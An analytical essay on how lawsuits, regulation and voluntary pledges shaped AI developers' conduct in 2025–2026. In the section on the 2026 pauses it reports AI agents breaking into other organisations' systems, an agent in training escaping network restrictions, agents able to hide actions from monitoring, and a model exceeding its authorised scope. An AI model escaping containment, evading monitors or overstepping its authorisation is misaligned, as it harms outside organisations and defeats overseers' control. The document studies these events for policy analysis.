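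Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. The legal problems are documented, but computing costs seem to have been the larger problem. From January to August 2026, computing cost about $7 million a month, more than the company had earned in its best month, so Character.AI would have lost money even without any lawsuits.

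The bankruptcy may also limit what later plaintiffs can recover. The company listed assets of only $50 million to $100 million and hopes to settle all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy court, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Plaintiffs had also sued Google, which employs the company's founders and has the money to pay damages. Google says it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

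OpenAI responded faster. On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post on how ChatGPT handles people in distress. The post says the company had planned to wait until after its next major update, but thought it important to say more sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, according to Arab News' *ChatGPT to get parental controls after teen’s death* (2025), and it launched them on 29 September. Parents can set hours when their child can't use ChatGPT, and they get an alert if a human reviewer thinks the child may be in danger.

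OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing said the company had "felt urgency around this for a while", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025). If so, the suit mainly affected when the controls were launched. The suit also brought enormous publicity, and OpenAI might have reacted the same way to a newspaper investigation without a claim for damages. Something similar happened in February 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without telling the police. Canadian regulators called for changes, and the company agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement, according to Engadget.

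More families sued OpenAI in November 2025, and one suit alleges that the company deliberately cut short its safety testing, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has kept adding safeguards since then, and says one improved ChatGPT's safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. That figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, and outsiders would need the test conversations to check it.

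Meanwhile, OpenAI is trying to narrow the law these suits rely on. It has asked a federal court to dismiss three cases over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, the company asked for dismissal again in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The judge in Garcia's case had let product liability claims go ahead. If other judges side with OpenAI, developers will have less to lose from future failures.

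### Anthropic's books

Legal risk changed how Anthropic acquired books before authors sued it for copyright infringement in August 2024, in a case it later settled. The company had downloaded millions of pirated books. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup recounted that Anthropic's staff had become less keen on training with them for legal reasons, and that the company began buying and scanning print books in 2024. The deterrence was incomplete because Anthropic kept the pirated files.

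Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If a lawful copy costs $30 to buy and scan, a developer that might have to pay $3,000 for each pirated copy would expect to save money by buying the book whenever the chance of having to pay exceeded about 1%.

The $1.5 billion payment was about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but only 0.8% of its $183 billion valuation that September, which reflected how much investors expected the company to grow. The models stayed in use, and other developers learned from the ruling that they could train on books they had bought. The case therefore changed how Anthropic gets its data but gave it no reason to train fewer models.

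### Signing the EU's code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out steps developers can take to show they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Soares reports that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and that Meta refused to sign. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

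The companies had no reason to sign such a code without the Act, so the law is a documented cause of the signatures. Its effect on safety is less clear. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, all eight companies had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. Companies that already did much of what the code requires could sign without changing much, and any that objected could decline to sign.

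Refusing to sign has had few consequences for Meta so far. It still has to obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way, and the Commission doesn't seem to have fined it. Signing didn't prevent failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the safety chapter about a year before their models broke into other organisations' systems.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during security tests, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills. It had also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

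OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped all runs of its most capable models that involved tools, including training and testing, and announced the pause on Friday 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So the pause began on the day of the incident, eight days before Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models. The eight states, the Public Citizen coalition and California sued after that, so their suits cannot have caused the pause.

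Earlier legal pressure could have contributed. Florida had already sued in June over ChatGPT's safety, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers since 2 August. The FTC had opened its investigation over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. After the Hugging Face attack, a jury might well have considered another serious escape reckless, and could then have awarded punitive damages. Developers do think about such costs. Anthropic told investors in October that an incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, Mint reports.

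But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even without the law. An agent that can escape a test environment also threatens the company's own systems, secrets and reputation with customers. OpenAI mentioned only containment in its public explanation, and no internal document has emerged showing that lawyers pressed for the pause. The law is a plausible cause, but current evidence better supports the incident itself as the reason for the pause.

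The second pause did lead to more careful work. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it fixed these flaws before resuming, and it now bars internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, even though some of those organisations could use that information to sue.

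An 11-day delay to a model that earns $30 million a day, like the one in the earlier example, would cost its developer about $330 million. OpenAI accepted the delay without being ordered to. Its actual cost may have been lower, because it could use some of the idle computing power to serve customers.

OpenAI also cited the pause in its response to Florida's motion of 28 September, WLRN reports. Three days later it resumed training, while the motion was still pending, and it announced this on 23 October. Resuming was consistent with OpenAI's promise to wait for additional safeguards, but Florida had asked for independent approval. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but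 they said they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

It is harder to tell whether liability influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve a release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Wheatley (2026), in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, covered the decision together with Florida's motion, but the only link between the two is that they became public on the same day. A company might shelve such a model because it fears lawsuits, or equally because businesses won't buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

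### Working on the law itself

A developer can also respond to an expected penalty by trying to change the law. Suppose a proposed rule would delay a model by three months and cost its developer $2.7 billion. Spending $100 million on politics would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the rule passing by more than 3.7 percentage points.

Developers want different rules for AI, and some spend money to get stricter ones. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour lighter, national regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

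AI developers' responses to California's bills suggest that the size of the penalty matters. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute if a violation caused serious harm. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, that is $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove most of the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs. After amendments partly met that request, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

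Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The company already published a safety framework, so the law would require little new from it and would impose the same requirements on its rivals. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with the state's.

In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company may have become more worried about the technology, but it had argued for federal regulation since at least 2024, and by this time it faced several states at once. It may also have acted out of self-interest, since a single national rule would bind its competitors and might override stricter state laws. The details of the bill it supports will matter more than its motives, particularly whether a regulator could fine a developer enough to change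 its plans.

The voluntary promises are weaker. On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law requires the signatories to keep the accord, so *F* is zero unless a broken promise also misleads customers or investors. The accord could also make binding rules seem less necessary to the administration, which prefers a "light touch", according to *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times.

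A voluntary promise is also easy to withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company made the change to avoid slowing its development.

Competition explains the change well enough on its own. A few weeks earlier, California had begun penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks, which also gave Anthropic a reason to promise less, but a $1 million fine is trivial compared with the cost of a pause. To preserve such pledges, a legislature would need to set minimum contents for the frameworks, because otherwise a company can drop a promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

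### Products changed more than pace

Product changes have generally lasted longer than the pauses. ChatGPT has kept its parental controls and gained other safeguards, and Character.AI gave up a whole group of users. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about two weeks and 11 days, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra between them, on 3 September. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 1 October, the day training resumed, OpenAI was rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT. No frontier developer is known to have abandoned a large training run because of a fine, a lawsuit or an investigation.

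Cost explains part of the difference. Parental controls take some engineering and perhaps drive away a few young users, while a long pause could lose a developer the lead that its valuation depends on. A company also needs only weeks to change what a chatbot tells children, and outsiders can check the result more easily than they can check a training run.

Plaintiffs and regulators had mostly asked for safer products until Florida's September motion. By early December no frontier developer was known to have received a binding order to slow down, so there is little evidence of how a developer would respond to one.
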